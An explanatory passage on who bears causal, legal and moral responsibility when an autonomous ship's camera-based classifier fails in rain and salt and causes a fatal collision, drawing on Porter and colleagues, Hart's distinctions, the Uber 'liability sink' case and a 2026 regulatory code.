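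It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them well enough. The system combines camera pictures with data from radar and other sensors, and its neural network was trained on poor images, but none as poor as these. It fails to classify the other vessel in time, and the ship does not turn. The other vessel's crew expect the ship to follow the COLREGs. Their tracking equipment shows its position, course and speed, but not what it is about to do. When they realise that it will not turn, they have no time to get clear, and several of them die.

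Porter and colleagues use distinctions from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate several kinds of responsibility for a collision. People are causally responsible if what they did, or failed to do, was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the collision. Many people can meet this test at once. Legal liability for negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and the duty was meant to prevent. People are morally responsible only if they were a cause, had a real choice, and could have foreseen the result. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or a reasonable standard of care. Software can be a cause, but it cannot be legally or morally responsible.

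Porter and colleagues leave regulators out of their diagrams. The last row of the table applies their method to one.

| | Causal | Legal | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Sent no command to turn | Had a duty to avoid the collision, but could hardly breach it by not sending a command that could not arrive | Not for the missing command, but possibly for failing to warn the other crew |
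| Owner | Left the cameras in poor condition | Possible claim for poor maintenance, and possible charges for running an unsafe ship | Probably: the owner could have had the lenses cleaned and could foresee the danger |
| Developer and shipbuilder | Supplied a system that could not classify the vessel, and judged it safe | Possible claim for a defective product | Depends on whether they could foresee so serious a failure |
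| Regulator | Agreed to let the ship operate autonomously | Depends on the law governing public bodies | Depends on whether it demanded enough evidence about bad conditions |

How far a failed link excuses the operator depends partly on how long the danger had been visible. If the link failed a minute after the danger appeared, the operator had little chance to act. If the operator had watched the vessels converge for 14 minutes, as in the crossing encounter, an earlier turn was possible and the failed link is a much weaker excuse. An operator who normally talks to other vessels through the ship's own radio loses that radio along with the link, and then needs a telephone line to the coastguard or a shore radio station to warn the other crew.

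Legal liability may not fall on the people most to blame. Tracing the neural network's failure to a particular decision by its developer could be extremely complicated, whereas it is easy to prove that there was salt on a camera lens. Porter and colleagues expect that claimants may therefore pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras. In their example, the successful claim is against the shipbuilder for a defective product.

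They also warn that the nearest person can become a "liability sink", who takes the legal blame for a failure that many people caused. Their real-world example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had also documented serious engineering failures, but only she was held criminally liable. A remote operator is in a similar position, as the last person who might have prevented a collision and the easiest to find afterwards.

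A regulator following the 2026 code would have had a chance to prevent this accident. Before approval, the company has to submit a test plan that considers unexpected inputs, system faults and fallback states. If the Administration accepted tests in which the link failed but the cameras were always clean, it missed the combination of a failed link and dirty cameras that killed the crew. No regulator can ask for tests of every combination, but rain and salt are common at sea, and the ship depends most on its cameras when the link is down and nobody ashore can see through them.

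The code would also add the ship's master, who remains responsible for the ship while the link is down and whom Porter and colleagues do not mention. One of their criteria for a fair role is that the person can perform it, and the master cannot do so then. The master's duty makes sense only if most of it comes before the link fails: checking the cameras, knowing what the ship will do if it loses contact, and keeping it in port if either is inadequate. A master responsible for six ships would have to do this for each of them.
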